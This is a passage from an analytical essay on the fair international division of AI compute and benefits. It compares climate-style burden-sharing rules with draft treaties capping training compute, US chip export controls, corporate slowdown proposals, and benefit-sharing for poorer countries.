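Shue objected in 1993 that these rules treat every tonne alike. He distinguished subsistence emissions, which people need for a minimally decent life, from luxury emissions. If everyone needs one tonne a year for food and heating, all of P's emissions are for subsistence, but only 10 million tonnes of R's are. Grandfathering would make P give up a third of its subsistence emissions while R still had 50 million tonnes of luxury emissions. On Shue's view, the whole cut should come from R's luxury emissions. He also wanted to keep subsistence allowances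 off the market, so that a poor government could not sell allowances its people need.

### Why training runs are not like tonnes of carbon

The harm from carbon depends on total emissions, but the danger from training AI depends much more on how much compute goes into a single system. A budget of 10²⁷ operations could train a thousand models with 10²⁴ operations each, or one far more capable model. If ten countries each held a permit for 10²⁵ operations and sold it to the same buyer, the buyer could train a model with 10²⁶. Trading carbon permits makes cuts cheaper without raising total emissions, but trading compute permits would help someone build the kind of system the limit was meant to prevent.

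Equal rights to build frontier systems would also be a mistake. If each system had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, 20 systems would together carry a risk of about 18 percent. Setting the same ceiling on the size of training runs in every country is a more sensible kind of equality.

Fair division makes more sense for the compute that people need to use AI. Twice as many chips can serve roughly twice as many users, so this compute adds up as emissions do. If the world had 20 million AI chips (an invented figure), equal shares would mean one chip for every 400 people, or 55,000 for Malawi. Those chips would need about 75 megawatts in a country where most homes have no electricity, so Malawi would do better with a right to computing time in a data centre abroad.

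The division would be safe only if nobody could secretly use the chips for training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between chips. Slow cables would not stop anyone from using an existing model to do harm.

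Shue's distinction suggests protecting uses of AI that meet basic needs, such as diagnosing tuberculosis where there are few doctors. Protecting these uses is a good reason to keep existing models available under any limit, but a weaker one to exempt new training runs, because a model trained to design medicines may also help someone design a toxin, and developers would have a strong incentive to describe their work as medical.

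A joint institution would do away with national rights to build altogether. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review several such plans. Tolga Bilge would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to train models with more than 10²³ operations, and would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ even there. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would set the first limit at 10²⁴ and give the work to a Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at a wide range of intellectual tasks.)

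A country with no AI industry could gain a great deal from a joint laboratory, since it would give up a right to build advanced AI that it cannot use and get a say in the work and a claim on the results. But it would get these only if the founders gave it a vote. If votes were proportional to contributions, the United States and China would control the laboratory, but if every state had one vote, neither would be likely to hand over its most valuable technology. States would then argue over votes instead of over who may build, and whoever won would control a laboratory with no competitor.

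### Two draft treaties

Two groups have written full treaty texts. Miotti (2023) drafted one in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* while working at Conjecture, an AI company. Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the other. MIRI is an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

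| | Miotti's draft, 2023 | MIRI researchers' draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | All states | All states, in a coalition led by the United States and China |
| Banned training | Above 10²⁴ operations | Above 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of an older model |
| Supervised training | Above 10²¹ | Above 10²² |
| Who adjusts the limits | All members at yearly meetings, and later an agency | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
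| Who pays for enforcement | Not specified | The United States and China, plus any state that joins them on the council |
| What other members get | A promise to work on sharing benefits | Monitored chips and continued use of existing models |

Miotti's draft would prohibit all members equally from developing, possessing or using systems above the limit, in both civilian and military work. Few such systems existed in 2023, but Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 by mid-2025. If the draft took effect today, a clinic in Kenya that relied on one of them would have to give it up, as would every other user.

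In return, members would promise to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. The article containing this promise is one sentence long and specifies no amount, deadline or recipient. The nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith was similarly vague.

The MIRI researchers' draft would demand more of the two frontier states. Both would have to stop training frontier models, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. China would get an equal vote although it has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. Both countries would also pay the coalition's regular budget, which is consistent with the responsibility and capability principles.

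Other members would pay nothing towards that budget but would give up a good deal of independence. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 3 × 10²² operations, far below the threshold for the ban, would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Nobody could sell chip-making equipment to India, even if India had joined, unless Washington and Beijing both agreed.

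Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states that stayed out, could impose sanctions on them, and could eventually act to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that a superintelligent system built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. If they are right about the danger, no state can claim a right to be left alone with such a project. But their argument supports the ban much better than the voting rule. They keep the council small so that it can act quickly, and it could still do so with three or four more members from regions that host no frontier developer. The draft allows the council to expand but leaves that decision to the two governments already on it.

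### A limit that has to fall

Stauffacher's threshold would weaken as developers learned to do more with less compute. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects a cap to weaken for the same reason. Miotti acknowledges in the draft that the thresholds will need to come down.

Suppose governments set a limit of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and want to hold capability constant. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, the limit for 2030 would be 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues take this threefold rate from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues estimated that the required compute halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over a year, that range corresponds to the required compute falling by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3.

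The rate of efficiency gains is probably higher now. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He does not give a rate of efficiency gains, so the last row of the table is only an illustration. The costs assume that an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour throughout and that 16 of them would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, as Scher and colleagues calculate.

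| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit in 2028 | Limit in 2030 | Cost of a run at the 2030 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.5 million |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $0.9 million |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | $90,000 |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 10²² | $7,000 |

On the same assumptions, a run at the 2026 limit would cost about $70 million. Few organisations outside the United States and China would spend that much on one run, so most governments could sign without restraining anyone. By 2030, at the threefold rate, the same protection would restrain any university or start-up with a million dollars to spend, including those in São Paulo, Bengaluru or Lagos. A government that signs because the cap restrains no one in its country today should therefore ask who will decide when to lower it. Under Miotti's draft, that government would have a vote,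 at least until the agency took over. Under the MIRI researchers' draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately, for 30 days, and the United States and China would then decide whether to keep the change.

Scher and colleagues would slow the fall by restricting research into more efficient training. They fear that home computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous, and that governments could not monitor them without intolerable intrusion. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so restricting it would shift much of the burden to a fairly small group. It would also protect latecomers from ever tighter limits. But it would close a poor country's cheapest route to a good general model of its own, because better algorithms are the main substitute for chips it cannot afford. Research on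 particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

States also need to know how a limit would end. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties, from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

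Finke warns that some actors may spend money to keep a limit in place after AI has become safe. Companies that trained the best models before the limit would have an obvious motive to do this. In his scenario, the first signatories are the NATO countries and China, so countries that joined later would depend on an organisation they had not helped to design. Limiting compute for a fixed period protects them better than an open-ended promise, if extending it also requires their votes.

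### Who would pay for a slower pace

Company leaders have proposed a milder kind of restraint. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. This began with an essay by Amodei that proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and said that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

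A limit on the rate of progress resembles grandfathering. If one company trains models with 100 units of compute and another with 60, and a rule lets each increase its compute by 20 percent a year, after three years they can use 173 and 104, and the gap widens from 40 units to 69. Under a ceiling of 100, the second company could catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei's stake in the outcome doesn't make his proposal wrong, since the leader may also know most about the danger, but it is a good reason for governments to choose the rule.

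China has more reason to object than the smaller American companies do. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. A slowdown of a year or two would use up the American lead over China, which Finke puts at around seven months, unless something also held China back. Export controls would let American companies be more careful without being overtaken, but China would bear much of the burden of that caution.

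In November, Amodei still wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls in place. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Delay would also harm patients. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Suppose that a million people died because a one-year delay held up new treatments. In a world of 8 billion people, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. But the people who would die from the delay are already ill, and they would give up their best hope of a cure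 so that others, mostly the young and healthy, would face less risk.

Delaying medical treatments is a serious objection to slowing all AI development, but a weaker one to slowing only the training of more powerful general models. Researchers could keep using existing models to look for treatments, and regulators could give priority to medical systems that pose little wider danger, though some benefits would still arrive later than they would without limits.

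Stokel-Walker notes that some countries gain more than others from fast AI development. Poor countries have the most to gain from better medicine and teaching, but they tend to wait longest for new technology. Effective combination treatment for HIV reached patients in rich countries in 1996, but few Africans received it before 2003. If an AI-designed medicine took seven years to reach poor countries, a year of pacing would make the wait eight years. Governments could make up for that year by getting the medicine to poor countries a year sooner after its approval. Amodei doesn't make pacing conditional on anything like this in either of his essays, but governments with no developers to slow down could reasonably demand it.

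### Limits already in force

The United States has restricted other countries' access to compute since October 2022 through export controls on advanced chips. It sets these rules alone, though foreign governments can influence them by complaining. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Four months later, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the system.

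The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100 chips at 15,824 units each. That many chips would be worth roughly $24 million at 2025 prices and make up a tiny fraction of a frontier data centre.

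The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might divert them to China. About 600 million people live in these five countries, and none of the countries hosts a frontier developer. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. A Brazilian firm therefore needs a licence to get chips for a data centre in São Paulo, while an American firm building next door does not. The public may comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

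None of the climate rules would divide compute in this way. Grandfathering would at least have limited American companies to their present share. The responsibility principle could justify restraint by China, but it would require at least as much from the United States. Indonesia and Brazil have done little to create the danger, and the capability principle gives no reason to burden them either.

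The best defence of the controls is that they are not meant to be a fair division of anything. No country has to sell technology with military uses to a rival, smuggling is a real problem, and a licence requirement is not a ban. This defence justifies American control over American sales, but it is less convincing for the parts of the rule that reach further. Morrison Foerster notes that the controls apply to foreign-made products containing American chips, however small the component, and to transfers within other countries. Pakistan's warning about technological exclusion applies fairly well to a Brazilian cloud company.

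The controls also put no limit on the most capable American models, so they can't replace a cap that binds both frontier states, but an offer to lift them could help to negotiate one. Under the MIRI researchers' draft, members could normally buy chips from one another, which would give China something valuable in return for accepting inspections and a limit on training. If Washington kept the controls whatever China agreed to, as Amodei recommends, it would have little to offer except the same limit on American companies. That might be enough if the limit was a fixed ceiling that Chinese developers could reach, but probably not if it was a limit on the pace of development that kept them seven months behind.

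## Is benefit-sharing a debt, aid or a price for cooperation?

If the United States lifted its chip controls in return for China accepting inspections and limits on training, access to the chips would be a price for cooperation. Chips sent to Malawi would be aid if the United States gave them out of generosity, or payment of a debt if it owed Malawi something for the risks that American companies create. The chips could be identical in all three cases, but the receiving government would have different rights in a later dispute over how to use them or whether the supply could stop.

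| | Debt | Aid | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the amount | What the giver owes | What the giver is willing to spend | What the two sides agree |
| Conditions | None | Whatever the giver attaches | The actions the giver is buying |
| Who controls the use | The recipient | Largely the giver | The recipient, within the agreed terms |
| When the giver may stop | Once it has paid in full | At any time | If the recipient breaks the terms |

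An employer can't withhold a worker's earned wages until she quits smoking, but it can offer her a bonus for quitting. Aid gives the recipient less protection than wages or a bonus. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, and cancelled most of its programmes, and countries that had relied on them could do little about it.

Even an unconditional debt doesn't oblige the debtor to hand over something dangerous. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates points out that you should not return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone mad, although it still belongs to him. A state that owed others a share in AI could likewise refuse to give them a model that helps people design pathogens, but it would then have to meet the debt in some other way. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh similarly argue that where sharing knowledge is dangerous, developers can provide tools or services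 that improve people's lives without the same risk.

### How much could be a debt

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue that AI developers owe the world a "debt of reciprocity". Developers use mathematics, science and writing accumulated over centuries, and they depend on teachers, miners and taxpayers in many countries today. The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people must pay for public benefits they receive without seeking them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies used public knowledge on an industrial scale to build commercial products, which is more than receiving a benefit.

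That is a good reply, but it doesn't tell a company how much to pay. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that major contributors may deserve more than others but offer no formula. Their argument from human rights is strong while people lack health care or schooling that technology could help provide, and it no longer applies once those needs are met.

Another argument is that developers may owe something to the people they expose to risk. This claim is the easiest to price, because negotiators can base the amount on the cost of defence and oversight. The incident offices and regional testing institutes described earlier might cost about $170 million a year. The clearest part of the debt is therefore fairly small, and anyone who wants larger transfers has to appeal to need, the broader claim of reciprocity or a bargain.

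### Three motives for sharing

Dennis and colleagues, in their 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, sort calls for benefit-sharing by motive:

- Growth and welfare: AI could raise incomes and improve public services in poorer countries, and sharing its proceeds could support workers who lose their jobs to automation.
- Technological self-determination: a country should be able to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue foreign control.
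- Geopolitical aims: a frontier state can use sharing to win support for safety rules, calm a race, protect itself from common threats, or gain allies and customers.

They describe growth and self-determination as altruistic motives, which makes them sound like reasons for aid. A transfer made for geopolitical reasons is usually closer to a price for cooperation. None of the motives they list reflects the view of a government that believes it is owed a debt.

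A state's motive for sharing benefits affects what it should share. Cheap access to an American model could raise incomes in Ethiopia and also make the country more dependent on the United States. Someone who cared mainly about growth would probably accept that dependence, while someone who cared about self-determination would rather pay for Ethiopian engineers.

Benefit-sharing meant to calm a race can intensify it. A promise to share the proceeds leaves the loser better off, so a country that is behind has less reason to take risks to catch up. But if the leader shares its technology, the other country may come close enough to think it can win. It might stay out of the race with a 5 percent chance of winning but join with a 30 percent chance. Dennis and colleagues draw this warning from formal models of competition by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe.

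Benefits that protect against a common threat are easier to share. The United States already gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in space, because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites. AI systems that detect disease outbreaks could be shared on the same basis. Systems that find software flaws are a harder case because they help attackers as well as defenders.

### A subsidised model with safety conditions

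Suppose a low-income country, K, wants to use a frontier model in its clinics and tax offices. A year's use would be worth $45 million to K and cost $40 million at the list price. K could instead run a free open-weight model, which is less capable but would bring a net benefit of $15 million. The developer's host state offers to pay $30 million of the bill if K records AI incidents, responds to warnings about stolen models and requires local data centres to report large training runs. These duties would cost K $2 million a year.

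K would pay $12 million in total for something worth $45 million, a net gain of $33 million. That is $18 million more than the open-weight model offers, so K accepts. Over the next three years it builds its records and staff training around the foreign model, after which switching to the open-weight one would cost $50 million.

| Millions of dollars, for one year | Before K signs | Three years later |
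|---|---|---|
| K's benefit with the subsidised model | 33 | 33 |
| K's benefit with the open-weight model | 15 | 15 |
| Cost of switching | 0 | 50 |
| What K would lose without the deal | 18 | 68 |

At the start, K would have rejected any extra demand that cost it more than $18 million. Three years later, it might accept demands costing up to $68 million to avoid losing access that year. The host state could ask for K's vote at the UN, or the company could insist that K use only its cloud services. Dennis and colleagues call this the danger of coercion. They add that a frontier state could create the need for its help by restricting trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offering to ease the restriction in return for concessions. Countries that now need American licences for advanced chips have reason to watch for this.

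K's rights depend on whether the $30 million is a debt, aid or a price. If it is a debt, K can ask for cash and refuse to treat the safety rules as a condition of payment, although it may have a separate duty not to shelter stolen models. If it is aid, the host state's parliament can remove it from next year's budget. If it is a price, K can object if the subsidy stops while K is still complying, and can stop complying in return. A poor country may be safer with a price than with aid if the contract limits the conditions to named safety duties, requires long notice before access ends, and lets someone independent decide whether K has broken the terms.

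Treating benefit-sharing as a price for cooperation has a serious drawback, because the benefits go to countries whose cooperation is valuable. Malaysia, which has data centres and handles many chips, could charge far more than Malawi. If this were the only form of benefit-sharing, the poorest countries might get almost nothing.

Some benefits should also not depend on whether K keeps its promises. If the host state stopped paying for K's incident office, a stolen model could run in K unnoticed and threaten the host state too. If K broke its promises, it would make more sense to suspend part of the subsidy for the model and keep paying for the office.

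### Dangers that come with the benefits

Most climate transfers, such as sea walls and solar panels, can't be turned into weapons, though nuclear power is the main exception. Chips, model weights and expertise can all help someone build or misuse a dangerous AI system, so some of the most generous ways to share AI are also the riskiest.

Suppose a donor gives a regional university centre 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices. Researchers could use them to study local diseases and build models for African languages. The centre could also perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. Both draft treaties described earlier would prohibit training runs larger than that.

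Publishing a model's weights carries a similar problem. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh praise Volvo for letting other carmakers use its three-point seat belt, which the engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959, without paying royalties. The design saved a great many lives and was easy to share safely, whereas a model with published weights could be used to attack a hospital.

Dennis and colleagues warn that having more frontier developers could also increase the pressure to skip safety tests. Poorer countries would be least able to cope with the consequences, so they have their own reasons to want some limits.

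Dennis and colleagues divide what states and companies can share into three forms. They can share the resources for making AI, including computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. They can share access to finished systems, through subsidies, lower prices in poor countries or open-weight models. Or they can share the financial proceeds, through pledges like the Windfall Clause, larger aid budgets, a global fund, or a public body that buys shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends. The table compares the main options. Its ratings are judgements and assume no special safeguards.

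| What is shared | Main benefit | Danger it could spread | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and internet connections | Makes other forms usable | Very low | Hardly |
| Money | Recipient chooses what to buy | Low | Only future payments |
| Tools for one task, such as spotting crop disease | Direct help with a known problem | Usually low | If the giver runs them |
| Online access to a general model | Many uses without a data centre | Moderate | Immediately |
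| Computing time in the cloud | Local research and models | Moderate to high | Immediately |
| Large numbers of chips | Independent computing power | High | Hardly |
| Weights of a highly capable model | Free use and adaptation | High | No |
| Expertise in frontier training | Lasting local skill | High | No |

Safeguards can lower some of these risks. A company that offers its model online can block dangerous requests, and a cloud provider can check whether a customer is training a large model. Controls built into chips may eventually do something similar, though Dennis and colleagues think they need much more research. But each of these safeguards lets a foreign company or government monitor the recipient, and often cut off its service. The arrangement that best prevents misuse therefore also gives the supplier the most power to coerce the recipient.

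Power lines, internet connections and money largely avoid this conflict, so they are the best benefits to share first. Dennis and colleagues also recommend acting immediately on digital infrastructure and narrow-purpose tools, though tools for designing medicines would still need checking.

Training engineers may achieve little if they then leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. A scholarship programme designed without regard to local jobs could end up supplying staff to companies in California.

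### What is on offer

The largest proposal for shared public money is a global fund, which a UN advisory body suggested in 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". Governments then asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity. His July 2025 report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), places countries in five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop leading models. Countries in the lowest tier need some computing power, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models.

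Guterres has since set the $3 billion target, which he said was less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to Digital Watch. The target does not commit anyone to pay, and voluntary financing makes the proposal aid, regardless of what donors may owe. *Objective 5.9*, a United Nations page that tracks progress, lists a milestone as completed, but that milestone was the submission of the 2025 report, not the creation of a fund.

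Governments would also have to decide how to divide the money. Equal shares for 130 developing countries would give India and Barbados $23 million each, or less than 2 cents per Indian and about $80 per Barbadian. If the fund paid the same amount per person, Barbados would get roughly $125,000, too little to run even a small incident office for a year. A basic sum for every country, plus an amount based on population, would avoid both results.

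Donors may also have conflicts of interest. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* notes that the UN's digital office already relies heavily on voluntary money, and argues that any new fund must guard against such conflicts. For instance, a cloud company that paid into the fund should have no say in which cloud services recipients buy.

China has moved faster to set up an institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia. By November the organisation had 38 founding members and was still preparing to operate fully, and China had become the first member to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World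 AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China says it will focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in the Global South.

President Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If 130 countries shared them equally, each would get fewer than eight places a year. That could make a real difference to a small regulator but would hardly change a country's economy. Jahangir and Hendrix reported that South Korea has proposed a Global AI Hub, which its president said would ensure that no country is excluded from AI's basic benefits.

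American programmes look more like sales promotion. The US Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American AI, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American technology, from chips to applications. These exports can help the countries that buy them, but if benefit-sharing is a debt, lending countries money to buy American products is a weak way to settle it. The administration also rejects global governance of AI and wants to keep benefit-sharing separate from common rules.

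The table separates what governments and companies have announced from what they have done. A dash marks the three sums that Dennis and colleagues report as pledges or plans without saying how much anyone had paid.

| Source | Announced | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| UN fund | Target of $3 billion | Report on financing options |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Capacity-building in the Global South | Agreement signed, and approved by China |
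| China's training offer | 5,000 places over five years | Five-year period began in 2026 |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | $100 million | — |
| Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and African partners, 2023 | £80 million ($100 million) | — |
| Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 in Kenya, 2024 | $1 billion for digital projects | — |
| US Export-Import Bank | Continuing loan programme | Nearly $8 million in AI financing approved, 2020 to 2023 |
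| Open-weight models | No commitment | Hundreds of millions of downloads by January 2025 |

Dennis and colleagues fear that large-scale benefit-sharing may be intractable, partly because donors often pay less than they promise. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 percent of national income as aid, and no court can make the others pay. Rival geopolitical aims are another obstacle, because states are least willing to share AI when it matters most for military and economic power.

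Companies face a similar temptation to revise voluntary promises once the sums become large, and OpenAI's restructuring shows how easily they can do so. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, although the non-profit kept a stake of about a quarter, which may prove very valuable.

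Open-weight models are an exception to this pattern of slow delivery, because developers have already published them and nobody has to apply for access. These models have probably done more to spread AI than any official scheme. But developers can keep the next version private, and users still need computers, electricity and people who can adapt the models.

### Have markets already spread AI?

Organised benefit-sharing may be redundant if companies already bring AI to everyone, and there is a good deal of evidence that they do. By January 2025, ChatGPT was available in all but seven UN member states, several leading models had free versions, and prices for a given level of performance were falling quickly. Some developers were losing money, so investors were in effect subsidising users.

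But making AI services available does not ensure that people can use them. In 2023 only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online, compared with about 90 percent in Europe and the Americas. A free chatbot could directly reach only that 37 percent, and a discount on a paid one would help only those among them who would buy it at the lower price. Access also varies within the region. One study that Dennis and colleagues cite found that 47 percent of urban residents had internet access, compared with 12 percent of rural residents. Women in the region were 37 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet.

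Cost matters more for heavy use. A $20 monthly subscription equalled at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues also put the price of moderate use of a leading model through a developer's own software at $18 a month, or about 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. These prices date from early 2025, and a tenfold fall would bring the Ethiopian figure below 2 percent. Falling prices may therefore solve much of the cost problem for older models, but they don't help villages without a connection.

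The UN's 2025 report found that returns in the least prepared countries are often too low, given the risk, to attract enough private investment to fill that gap. It suggested that these countries combine a small amount of local computing power with cloud services, and pay for both with taxes, philanthropy or aid. In 2024, 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, so many had not yet decided what to buy.

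The claim about markets is therefore mostly right for chatbots used by people who are already online, but mostly wrong for connections, skilled staff and public institutions. Paying for ChatGPT subscriptions in Nairobi's business district would largely duplicate what companies already do. The money would be better spent connecting a rural clinic, where one nurse could bring AI's benefits to hundreds of patients who have never been online.
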